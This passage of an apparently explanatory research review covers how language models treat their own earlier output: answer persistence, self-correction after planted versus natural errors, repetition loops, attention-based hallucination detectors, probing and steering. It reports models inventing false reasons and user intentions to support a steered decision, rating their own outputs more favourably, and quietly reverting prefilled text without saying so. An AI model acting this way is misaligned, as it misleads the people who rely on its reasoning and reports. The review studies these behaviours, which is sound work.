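In both of these studies, the errors in the model's turn came from someone else. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) instead used answers that the model had sampled itself. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then could change its answer in a second turn, sometimes after advice attributed to another language model. The researchers either left the first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

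The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer. On average, seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in that option by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it gave the model no new information about the city. The model appears to count its own choice as evidence, as the self-delusion argument predicts.

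In another version, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The model then gave a different answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made a difference. The self-delusion argument doesn't fully explain this, because an answer from another competent model is also evidence. The result fits better with a tendency for the model to stay consistent with its own earlier statements.

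That tendency has limits. On a very easy task, deciding which of two numbers is even, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not just copying whatever appeared in its turn.

These results show that a model is more likely to keep an answer when it sees the answer as its own. They don't show that *errors* persist more than correct answers, since about three-quarters of the latitude answers were right, and keeping those is desirable. As in Nam and colleagues' test, a repeated wrong answer is the original mistake, not a new one, and the reply is too short to include reasons that might be rationalisations.

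### Training data as a cause

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People prefer polished answers, so these examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "However" in several training sets. In five common sets of ordinary instruction data, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained at most one. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The difference is partly due to length, because written-out reasoning is much longer than an ordinary answer. The list also includes "But" and "No", which often don't signal a correction.

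Fine-tuning provides a more direct test. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short pieces of reasoning that included corrections.

| Set | External error, before → after | Internal error, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

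The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Most of the drop came from higher accuracy on internal errors, but on the first two sets the model also got worse at external errors, which also shrinks the measured blind spot. If accuracy on external errors had stayed the same, the blind spots on those sets would have been about 22% and 44% instead of 9% and 35%. More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking.

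This shows that such data can reduce the blind spot, but not that a lack of it caused the blind spot, since the examples also teach a model to keep reasoning after a tentative answer. Testing the cause would require training the same base model on examples with and without corrections, keeping their length and content otherwise similar.

Qwen3 also shows that having seen corrections in training isn't enough to make a model correct itself. After internal errors, the same Qwen3-32B network reached the right answer 89.4% of the time with thinking on but only 4.5% with thinking off. Adding "Wait" with thinking off raised accuracy to 79.3%. Training had evidently made the model able to correct its errors, but whether it did so depended on the mode.

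### Natural errors are harder to catch

The 64.5% figure is for errors that a model would often not have made itself. To see how far it applies to a model's own errors, Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. He showed these mistakes to the same models in a user's message, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of errors.

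Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 65.2% of external errors on GSM8K-SC but only 9.9% of its own in a collection of mathematical mistakes. Some problems in that collection are very hard, but the figure rose only to 12.4% without the two hardest sources. Changing the apparent author therefore makes little difference to most natural errors. Missing knowledge may explain many of these errors, since a model that can't solve a problem still can't when someone else appears to have made the mistake.

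Tsui regards the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. But the share may not measure the effect of attribution at all. Tsui selected errors that the model had failed to correct in its own turn, so the success rate there was zero. A fresh attempt at the same question, with no wrong answer in the prompt, might also succeed in a few per cent of cases. Comparing that rate with the 4.3% to 10.8% would show whether seeing the error in a user's message helped.

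Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a large difference between inserted and natural errors even after training models to catch mistakes. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

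The researchers then cut off new solutions just after the first error and let the models continue. Some errors were inserted, while others came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions and were therefore close to the model's own. The table shows how often the models recognised the errors.

| Model and task | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
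| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, the models still recognized errors fairly well, but the share of errors they also corrected fell from 99% to 40%. After flagging a mistake, they often wrote the same wrong step again.

The inserted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 inserted errors at the same point in each solution. For at least 95% of the natural errors, one of the inserted errors matched exactly. The difference must therefore lie in where errors occur. Training placed the inserted errors at random steps, most of which the model can do correctly. Natural errors occur at steps where the model has already miscalculated, so a second calculation is likely to go wrong too.

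Difficulty doesn't explain everything. Checking a Sudoku move against the rest of the grid is much easier than finding the move, yet Qwen2.5 still missed 92% of natural errors. The training also improved overall accuracy only slightly, by less than 5 points on multiplication and by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models. This limits the training-data explanation too, since examples of corrections don't help much if they correct mistakes the model wouldn't make.

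### Certainty about one's own text

Natural and inserted errors may also differ in how expected they are. A model must have given some probability to any wrong token it samples, while an experimenter can insert one to which the model gave almost no probability. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied how models respond to such differences, though with ordinary text rather than errors.

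They measured the entropy H of a model's prediction for the next token, without the normalisation that Wan and colleagues used, so two equally likely tokens give about 0.69. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own answers and 1.74 on web pages. That comparison is weak evidence about authorship, because web pages are also a different kind of text. In a better test, five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 questions. Each model then processed all five sets of answers, placed in its own turn, and was most certain on the answers it had written. If the difference came only from one model writing more predictable text, all five would have been most certain on that model's answers.

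The effect depends on model size and training. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 units of entropy at about 70 billion. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, which is available at several stages of training, showed almost no effect after pretraining. After fine-tuning on example answers, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended it to text in the user's turn and text without chat formatting. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then increased it.

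G. and Lindsey next tested whether surprise could be part of the mechanism. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. They took a fixed context, added one token with a high or low probability, and compared the entropy before (H) and after (H′). The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

A token that is more surprising than expected therefore makes the model less certain about what comes next. The slope a was similar in all conditions. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative at the start of an assistant's answer, so the model became more certain there even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

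G. and Lindsey found internal states that track how surprising the latest token was, and their steering results suggest that these states affect Llama's entropy. Its entropy rose when they moved its state towards the pattern for surprising tokens and fell when they moved it towards the pattern for expected tokens. Similar steering with the states that track entropy itself had little effect.

Even a model's own words can surprise it, as foreign text does, if they don't fit what it was about to write. When asked to think of a food, assistant models usually settle on one before they write anything. G. and Lindsey started a model's answer to this request with "Haggis is", a phrase it had written when asked to describe haggis. The model was less certain in the rest of its answer than when it had been asked about haggis.

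These findings suggest the hypothesis that a model stays more confident after a mistake it sampled than after one someone inserted. Suppose a model samples a wrong digit to which it gave a probability of 0.3. The surprise is 1.2, compared with 6.9 if an experimenter inserts a digit with a probability of 0.001. The model should be less certain after the inserted digit, which may make a correction more likely. After the sampled digit, it should be more confident in whatever follows, including reasons for the mistake.

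This is an inference, because G. and Lindsey didn't measure whether models corrected anything. Higher entropy spreads probability over other continuations, which may include new errors as well as corrections. The hypothesis fits the results of Wu and colleagues and the finding that the R1 models recovered much more often from planted errors than from their own. Question difficulty could also produce both patterns.

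If the hypothesis is right, experiments with planted errors overstate how often models recover in ordinary use. Two other findings add to the doubt about such experiments. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same output more favourably when it appears in their own turn, especially when they actually produced it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models can tell when text has been inserted into their turn, or return to their usual answer without saying so.

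Experimenters can avoid much of this by using errors that the model samples itself. They can take a step that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, sample it repeatedly from the same context, and let the model continue from one correct version and one wrong version. The question and the earlier text are identical, so difficulty can't explain a difference in what follows. This method can't be used for steps that the model always gets wrong, which are probably also the ones where it is least likely to recover.

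## What attention to earlier output shows

Repetition is the best-documented case of a model's output reinforcing itself. With greedy decoding, small models often repeat a sentence until they reach the length limit. Researchers have traced much of this repetition to particular attention heads. They have had less success linking attention to factual errors.

### Repetition that builds on itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in a 16-layer transformer with 750 million parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They fed the model each one repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. More than 90% of tokens were more likely in the second copy than in the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Only the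 number of copies changed, so the difficulty of the text can't explain the rise.

Sentences that started out more likely gained probability faster. Greedy decoding produces likely sentences, so a model's own output is especially prone to this effect, and experiments with planted text could understate the effect.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to avoid loops, using artificially repeated sentences and a loss that was lowest when each token's probability was a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous copy of the sentence. The model then repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. Loops are therefore not an inevitable result of a model conditioning on its own output.

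In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), Yan, Xu and colleagues found the same effect in larger models. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies of a sentence greatly raised its probability in every model they tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. This was true even of strings of random tokens, which had shown a weaker effect in the 750-million-parameter model.

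They then kept only two tokens of each string fixed and replaced all the others with new random tokens in every copy. When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, several copies raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4. When other tokens separated them, that probability rose to about 0.2, regardless of the distance between them. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Assigning higher probability to words that have already appeared helps a model predict ordinary text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. For example, an article about a crater keeps repeating the crater's name.

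### The induction circuit

A pair of attention heads in different layers can make a model copy from earlier text. For example, if the text so far is "Answer is A. Answer is", the pair can lead the model to predict "A" again. Elhage and colleagues called the head in the later layer an induction head.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. The position of "A" then holds the information that "is" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "is" computes a query that matches keys carrying this information, so it attends to "A". The value it copies from there raises the score of "A" as the next token.

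The softmax function helps explain why more copies strengthen the effect. Suppose each matching position scores 4 and 100 other positions each score 0. The exponential of 4 is about 55, so one match receives 55/155, or 35%, of the head's attention. Ignoring the extra words in each copy, five matches together receive 73% and ten receive 85%. The total levels off because it can't exceed 100%.

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) looked for these heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They repeated random 50-token sequences and ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how strongly each attended to the matching place in earlier copies. They also identified *repetition neurons*, units in the feedforward networks that become more active once a loop has begun. They then tested both the heads and the neurons by ablating them, or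 switching them off.

In 100 texts that originally contained loops, switching off the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition. But switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat, and switching off more of the top-ranked heads caused some of the repetition to return. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers reduced repetition by up to 40%.

The same components help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Doan and colleagues showed the model ten labelled sequences and asked it to classify another, for instance by whether its letters repeated, as in XHXH. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads lowered the share of patterned sequences it recognised by 53 to 77 percentage points, and switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers lowered it by only 2 to 7 points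 and still reduced repetition.

This overlap makes it more plausible that self-conditioning in the running-sum task is a form of in-context learning, as Sinha and colleagues suggested, but doesn't establish it. The totals in that task keep changing, so a model that only copied earlier tokens would not produce the next total.

### Loops that begin before there is anything to copy

An induction head needs an earlier copy, so it can't explain how the first repetition begins. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, present evidence for a second mechanism. They gave Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. Greedy decoding led to repetition in 82% of cases. For each loop, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated phrase, written twice. Both prompts led to the same loop, so its wording can't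 explain any difference between the two cases.

The model's confidence was already high in the first cycle after human-written prompts, whereas after artificial prompts it started low and rose quickly. Selection partly explains this difference, because the researchers kept a human-written prompt only if it led to a loop.

The heads involved also differed. Mahaut and Franzon converted each head's output into scores for possible next tokens, then compared the score for continuing the loop with the score for the likeliest alternative. In Pythia-1.4B, two heads favoured the loop in both conditions, but after human-written prompts they reached full strength only in the second cycle, when there was a first cycle to copy. Another head favoured the loop only after human-written prompts, where most of the remaining heads also favoured it slightly. Induction may therefore maintain a loop that a more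 diffuse process has started. The scores are estimates because the conversion was itself fitted, and the researchers did not test the heads' role by switching them off.

Researchers also disagree about whether repetition comes from the training text or from the trained network. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 models. Each model started with two random tokens, then repeatedly added the most likely next token and dropped the oldest, so its context was always two tokens. Vera Zúñiga measured the share of 96 starting pairs that ended with one token repeating forever.

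Pythia and GPT-Neo models learned from the same dataset, but the share was 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M. It ranged from 37% to 80% for Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and from 0% to 5% for GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion. The most common final token was usually a line break in both families, but they differed in whether a line break led to another line break.

Training text and size therefore don't fully determine this behaviour. But Vera Zúñiga points out that a comparison of finished models can't overturn experiments that changed the training text and observed the effect on repetition. It also can't identify which feature of the network matters. The two-token window is also very restrictive. With a 16-token window, the share fell to zero in four of six models, so the result may be weak evidence about loops in long texts.

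Loops also occur in reasoning models. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. The table gives the share of problems on which a model repeated digits or statements.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| R1-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
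| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

These rates are for problems chosen to cause loops. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the same models looped at most 10% of the time, and the two closed models never did.

In R1-14B, statement loops often followed a run of failed attempts at self-correction, in which many sentences began with "But" or "Wait". The model's internal states began to cycle while the wording was still changing, so the model was repeating ideas before it repeated sentences. The word "Wait" helped Tsui's models correct a planted error, but evidently it doesn't always lead to a correction.

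Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping texts with 50 others and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" received an unusually large share of attention just before a loop. They call this a key driver of the loop. But these words had also become more common at that point, so their total share of attention could have grown even if each one received no more than before.

### Copying a phrase and defending a claim

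The induction circuit works on true sentences, false sentences and strings of random words, so it can lead a model to repeat a false statement. A model that has written "9791 is not prime" becomes more likely to write those words again, but this repeats the original mistake rather than adding a new one.

Copying alone doesn't explain how a model defends a false statement. After answering "No", GPT-4 wrote that 9791 equals 13 × 751, using factors that were new to the text and consistent with that answer. An induction head could help with the form of such an explanation, but a complete account would have to show how the word "No" made false factors more likely.

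Copying can still cause a new mistake when questions differ but their answers have the same form. In one example from Yan and colleagues, LLaMA-65B had to judge whether a sentence about a company was positive. After demonstrations that repeatedly paired "Answer:" with "True", it answered "True" for a sentence reporting a 5% fall in circulation revenue. The mistake came from the uniformity of the earlier answers, which could have had the same effect even if they were all correct. To attribute such a mistake to earlier errors, an experimenter would need to compare the results with those from an equally repetitive but correct record.

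### Late errors in long summaries

Attention studies of factual errors usually test whether a model has stopped using its source and begun to rely on its own text. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, in which four models summarised documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into single facts, used another model to score how well the document supported each fact, and compared the last fifth of the summary with the first four-fifths.

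In Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries of Wikipedia articles, support (scored from 0 to 100) was about 3 to 13 points lower in the last fifth. The paper prints two different sets of results for this model, both within that range. Mistral-7B showed no consistent decline, with its last fifth ranging from 2 points better to 6 points worse.

The two models' attention patterns also differed. Yang and colleagues averaged the attention weights between each 100-token block of the document and summary and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. For Llama, they report nearly four times as much attention for the last sentence as for the other two. For Mistral, the weights were similar for all three sentences. They conclude that more attention to generated text is associated with more hallucination.

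The two models compared here differ in many other ways, and the sentences compared have different surroundings. Attention is often stronger to nearby tokens, and late sentences are the only ones with only generated text nearby. The first sentence has no output before it.

In the same study, support scores for human-written summaries of news articles didn't decline at the end, so the decline isn't simply a feature of summaries. The study also tested AdaCAD, a decoding method meant to keep the output closer to the document. AdaCAD raised Llama's average support score in the first four-fifths of the output from 74 to 80, but the score in the last fifth stayed at 64. If the late errors came mainly from the model using the document too little, we would expect AdaCAD to raise that score too.

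### Why attention to output grows with length

Yang and colleagues also report that, in most models, attention became more concentrated on generated tokens as the summary grew. Some growth is unavoidable. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a prompt of P tokens and an output of G tokens, the output receives

G/(P + G)

If attention is spread evenly over a 1,000-token prompt and 500 generated tokens, the generated tokens receive a third of it, whatever their content. At 2,000 generated tokens, they receive two-thirds. Unsupported claims also become more common later in many texts, as the results for Qwen3 and GPT-4o showed. A study could therefore find that errors correlate with attention to output merely because both increase with length.

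One remedy is to compare averages per token. Lookback Lens, a hallucination detector that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for every head, as *LEMON* (2026) explains. If A_p is the average weight on a prompt token and A_r the average weight on an earlier response token, the ratio is

ρ = A_p/(A_p + A_r)

The detector treats a low ratio as a sign of possible hallucination. For a head that attends evenly to every token, ρ is always 0.5, regardless of length. But many heads attend unevenly. The table compares an even head with one that always gives half its attention to the prompt and half to the output, again with a 1,000-token prompt.

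| Generated tokens | Even head: share on output | Even head: ρ | Half-and-half head: share on output | Half-and-half head: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.09 |
| 500 | 33% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 67% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.67 |

For the second head, the total share is stable and the ratio rises with length, which would make later text look safer. No single formula corrects for length in every head, so comparing right and wrong statements at the same position is better.

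In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) use a detector that adds up the attention from each new token to a source passage. They propose also giving the detector the passage's current share of the whole text, so that it can allow for the dilution of attention as the text grows.

Researchers tested several detectors on Llama-2-7B and measured the chance that each would rank an unfaithful stretch of text above a faithful one, where 50% is no better than guessing. A version of Lookback Lens that they trained on summaries scored only 52% on questions and answers. Their own detector scored 66% to 72%. Attention evidently carries some information about errors, but a pattern that indicates an error in one task may mean little in another.

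Matys and colleagues also point out that a model computes its attention before it draws the next token. If it gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, the attention weights are the same whichever one it draws. Attention at that step can therefore show that the model was at risk of making an error, but not why it drew the wrong digit. A mistake can affect attention only from the next step onwards.

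### Less attention to the preceding token

Some evidence points in the opposite direction from the summarisation study. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2026) found that a few heads attend less to the immediately preceding token when an answer is wrong. Asked what King Henry holds in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned a falcon, though the right answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in the 29th layer usually gave the preceding token a high weight, but the weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

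The researchers then compared good and bad answers to other questions. Attention to the preceding token differed clearly between the two in the head of each layer that attended to it most, but the difference nearly disappeared when they averaged all the heads. It was smaller for the token two places back and almost zero for earlier tokens.

Their detector combines this weight with the model's confidence. For token i, with probability p_i and weight a_i on the token before it, the score is

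c_i = αp_i + (1 − α)a_i c_{i−1}

A low score suggests an error. For models without instruction training, α is set to 0.2. With that setting, if a token's probability p_i is 0.9 and the previous token's score is 0.5, an attention weight of 0.8 on the previous token gives a score of 0.50, while a weight of 0.2 gives 0.26.

Across 12 datasets, the method scored 0.413 with Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Without the attention weights, it scored 0.330. A different detector that used only attention scored 0.144 after being improved with the same choice of heads. So attention adds information, but much of the performance comes from the probabilities.

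These results don't conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who looked at whole sentences in long summaries, but they do show that attention to earlier output doesn't always indicate errors. They also concern a different stage of the process. The token before "falcon" was not a mistake, so the drop may mark where an error begins, but it doesn't show how an error spreads. The formula doesn't represent errors spreading through attention either, because more attention to the preceding token always raises the score, even when that token was doubtful.

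Which earlier text a prediction depends on also varies with the kind of word. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traces each prediction back to the words that contributed to it, instead of reading raw attention weights. Linking words such as "the" and "which" depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while words with more content also drew on distant text. In its examples, hallucinated words, like linking words, depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence. A comparison of right and wrong tokens could therefore be misleading if one group contained more linking words.

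### Models that describe images

Researchers have also studied this question in models that describe images, where they can check whether a mentioned object is really there. In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) used the total attention to earlier output in a model's first layer to detect invented objects. Across three models and two datasets, this score ranked an invented object above a real one 85.0% of the time. Because the score is a total, it may partly reflect how late in the description an object appears. A separate score, which compared predictions for the real image with those for other images and didn't use attention, reached 82.2%. Position may also affect this score, because *NoLan* (2026) reports that predictions made with and without the image become more alike as a description continues. In *Attention Reallocation*, Tu, Ye and colleagues (2025) intervened during generation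 by moving some attention from earlier output to the image. This reduced hallucinations, and in one example it replaced invented people with a car that was in the picture. The change both weakened the influence of earlier output and strengthened that of the image, so the improvement doesn't show that errors in the earlier output had caused the hallucinations.

### What attention weights leave out

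An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a high weight need not mean a large contribution. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a full stop whose value vector has size 0.1, and 5% to a wrong number whose value vector has size 4. The contributions have sizes 0.04 and 0.2, so the wrong number contributes five times as much with an eighth of the weight.

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. It often goes to the first tokens of a text or to punctuation such as full stops. Researchers call these tokens *attention sinks*, and *SAGE* (2026) notes that they receive a great deal of attention despite carrying little meaning of their own. Sinks in the model's output increase the measured attention to output without showing that the model is relying on any earlier claim.

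But a full stop can also pass information from a false claim in the sentence before it to later tokens. We can't tell from the attention weights alone whether it is doing this or is just an attention sink that passes on no information.

Even when an earlier mistake contributes heavily to later output, the model may be correcting it, rationalising it or inheriting it. A model has to use the wrong 96 to reject it ("5 × 16 is 80, not 96"), to defend it, or to correctly add 4 to it and write 100. All three could produce strong attention to the same token.

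A better study would sample a right and a wrong version of the same step from the same context, keep only pairs of equal length, and measure attention to that step from the same later positions. It should choose which attention heads to analyze using separate data, since some of a thousand heads will show a difference by chance. It should also weight attention by the size of the value vectors, report attention sinks separately, and sort the later text by whether it corrects the step, builds on it or argues for it.

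Comparing how models attend to wrong and right earlier steps could show that they attend to them differently. To show that attention to wrong steps causes new errors, researchers would also have to block that attention and check whether the errors become less common.

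## Tests that intervene on the model's internal states

To find out whether an earlier mistake causes later ones, researchers can change something inside the model and see whether its output changes. They can block attention to the mistake, steer the model's internal states, or patch in states from another run. Many studies start with a probe, which measures what the states contain without changing them.

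### What each method can establish

A linear probe takes the residual stream h at some position, computes w · h using a vector w learned from examples, and predicts one label when the result is high and another when it is low. Accurate predictions on new examples show that the state contains information about the label. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that they don't show that the model uses this information. A probe can also respond to something that occurs alongside the label. For example, Phan and colleagues' first classifier for the critique vector partly detected flawed reasoning instead of recovery from it.

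Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the stream. If this changes the model's behaviour more than equally large changes in other directions do, the direction can influence that behaviour. But strong steering can make the output incoherent, and a direction may represent several things at once, as Tsui's role direction may. The direction that best predicts a behaviour may also not be the best one for changing it, as *ChainSearch* (2026) notes about its own probes for correct reasoning.

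Activation patching and attention blocking change what a model reads from an earlier token in different ways. In the first section's example, an attention head's output was 2.9 after a correct token and −2.4 after a wrong one with a different value. Patching in the correct token's value restores the output to 2.9, although the text still contains the wrong token. Blocking sets the wrong token's attention score to minus infinity, so its weight falls to zero, the weights of the other two positions rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output becomes 0.73. Patching therefore compares the wrong token with a correct one, while blocking compares it with no token, which is an unfamiliar situation for the model.

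A successful patch shows that the new state is enough to change the outcome in that context, but a failed patch shows less because other states may carry the same information. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied a small Qwen model in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They copied the outputs of attention heads from runs where the model reasoned step by step into runs where it answered directly. Patching one head at a time made no meaningful difference, but patching a selected set of heads together moved the model's predictions towards those it made with reasoning. Testing whether the model needed these heads required switching them off, which disrupted its correct answers.

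Blocking attention can also miss an effect when information can travel by several routes. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied models that write a list of letters about an image, separated by commas. When the comma could not attend to the letter before it, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of cases. Blocking only the 64 most important attention heads produced repeats in 16.5%, and blocking 64 random heads produced none. Information about the letter could reach the comma in either of two ranges of layers, so blocking just one range would have made the letter seem not to matter.

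Information from an earlier token can also reach a later one through the tokens between them. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the final position to a question, but the punctuation and instruction tokens after the question had already attended to it and could pass its content on. Blocking attention from a single position therefore measures only the direct route.

In the list of letters, reading an earlier answer *prevented* the model from repeating it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports a similar effect for factual questions with several right answers, where the answers already given help the model avoid repetition. Earlier output can therefore have a strong causal effect on later output without being reinforced.

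### An answer that a probe can read before the reasoning

In March 2026, Cox and colleagues combined probing with steering. Their five models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the residual stream at the colon. Its direction was

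w = average of h before "yes" answers − average of h before "no" answers

The table shows the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" run above a random "no" run. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sport | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
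| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

Even where the probe was nearly perfect, contrary reasoning in the text could evidently override a model's early leaning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "...", the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers replaced it with a subtly wrong version, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms.

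For the steering test, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of w to the residual stream at every token it generated. As a control, they used random directions of the same length at right angles to w. In all 20 combinations, w changed more answers than the control. The gap was widest for the two largest models, whose answers the random directions changed least.

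Even the control changed about half the answers at high strengths, as one would expect if it had reduced the model to guessing between yes and no. A 50% flip rate is therefore weak evidence without such a comparison.

The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one example about sport, the unsteered model answered correctly, while the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and called an implausible statement plausible. GPT-5-mini judged whether the steered reasoning contained false premises and whether the answer followed from them. It judged a random sample of 200 cases twice.

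| Reasoning before the wrong answer | First judgement | Second judgement |
|---|---|---|
| False premise, answer follows | 47 | 41 |
| False premise, answer does not follow | 108 | 122 |
| True premises, answer does not follow | 40 | 35 |
| No fault found | 5 | 2 |

In the first judgement, 155 of the 200 cases contained a false premise, but the answer followed from the stated premises in only 47. Cox and colleagues call only these 47 confabulation. Cases in the second row became more common as steering got stronger, so some of them probably reflect damage to the model's reasoning.

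Even the 47 cases are hard to interpret without a baseline. A wrong answer can't follow from true premises by valid steps, so any reasoning written for a wrong answer must contain a false premise or a faulty inference, and ordinary mistakes would fall into the same categories. Showing that steering makes a model invent support would require comparing these cases with wrong answers the same model gives without steering.

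Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly made the word "yes" or "no" more likely. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. They also tried the method on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. On questions about anachronisms, a probe predicted the model's answers with a score above 0.9, but steering hardly changed them.

### Decisions about using a tool

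Other reasoning models do respond to this kind of steering. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide to call a tool, such as a weather service, or to reply without one. A probe of the model's state just before the reasoning began predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks tested. Steering at the highest strength changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. Steering with an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false logic task, changed no decisions.

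In one case, a user asked the model to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play the song. With steering, its reasoning ended in a call to the tool, which set the volume to 100.

Two other models classified how the reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and in 53 of these they found invented facts, settings or user intentions. The combined results for both models and both benchmarks depend heavily on the direction of the change:

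| Change caused by steering | Cases on which the judges agreed | Mainly invented support |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call to tool call | 161 | 108 (67%) |
| Tool call to no tool call | 88 | 4 (5%) |

Making a tool call often requires details that the user hasn't given, but declining to make one doesn't. The models may therefore have invented some details to complete the call, and the inventions don't show that the models make up reasons for whatever decision steering imposes on them.

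### A word the model did not choose

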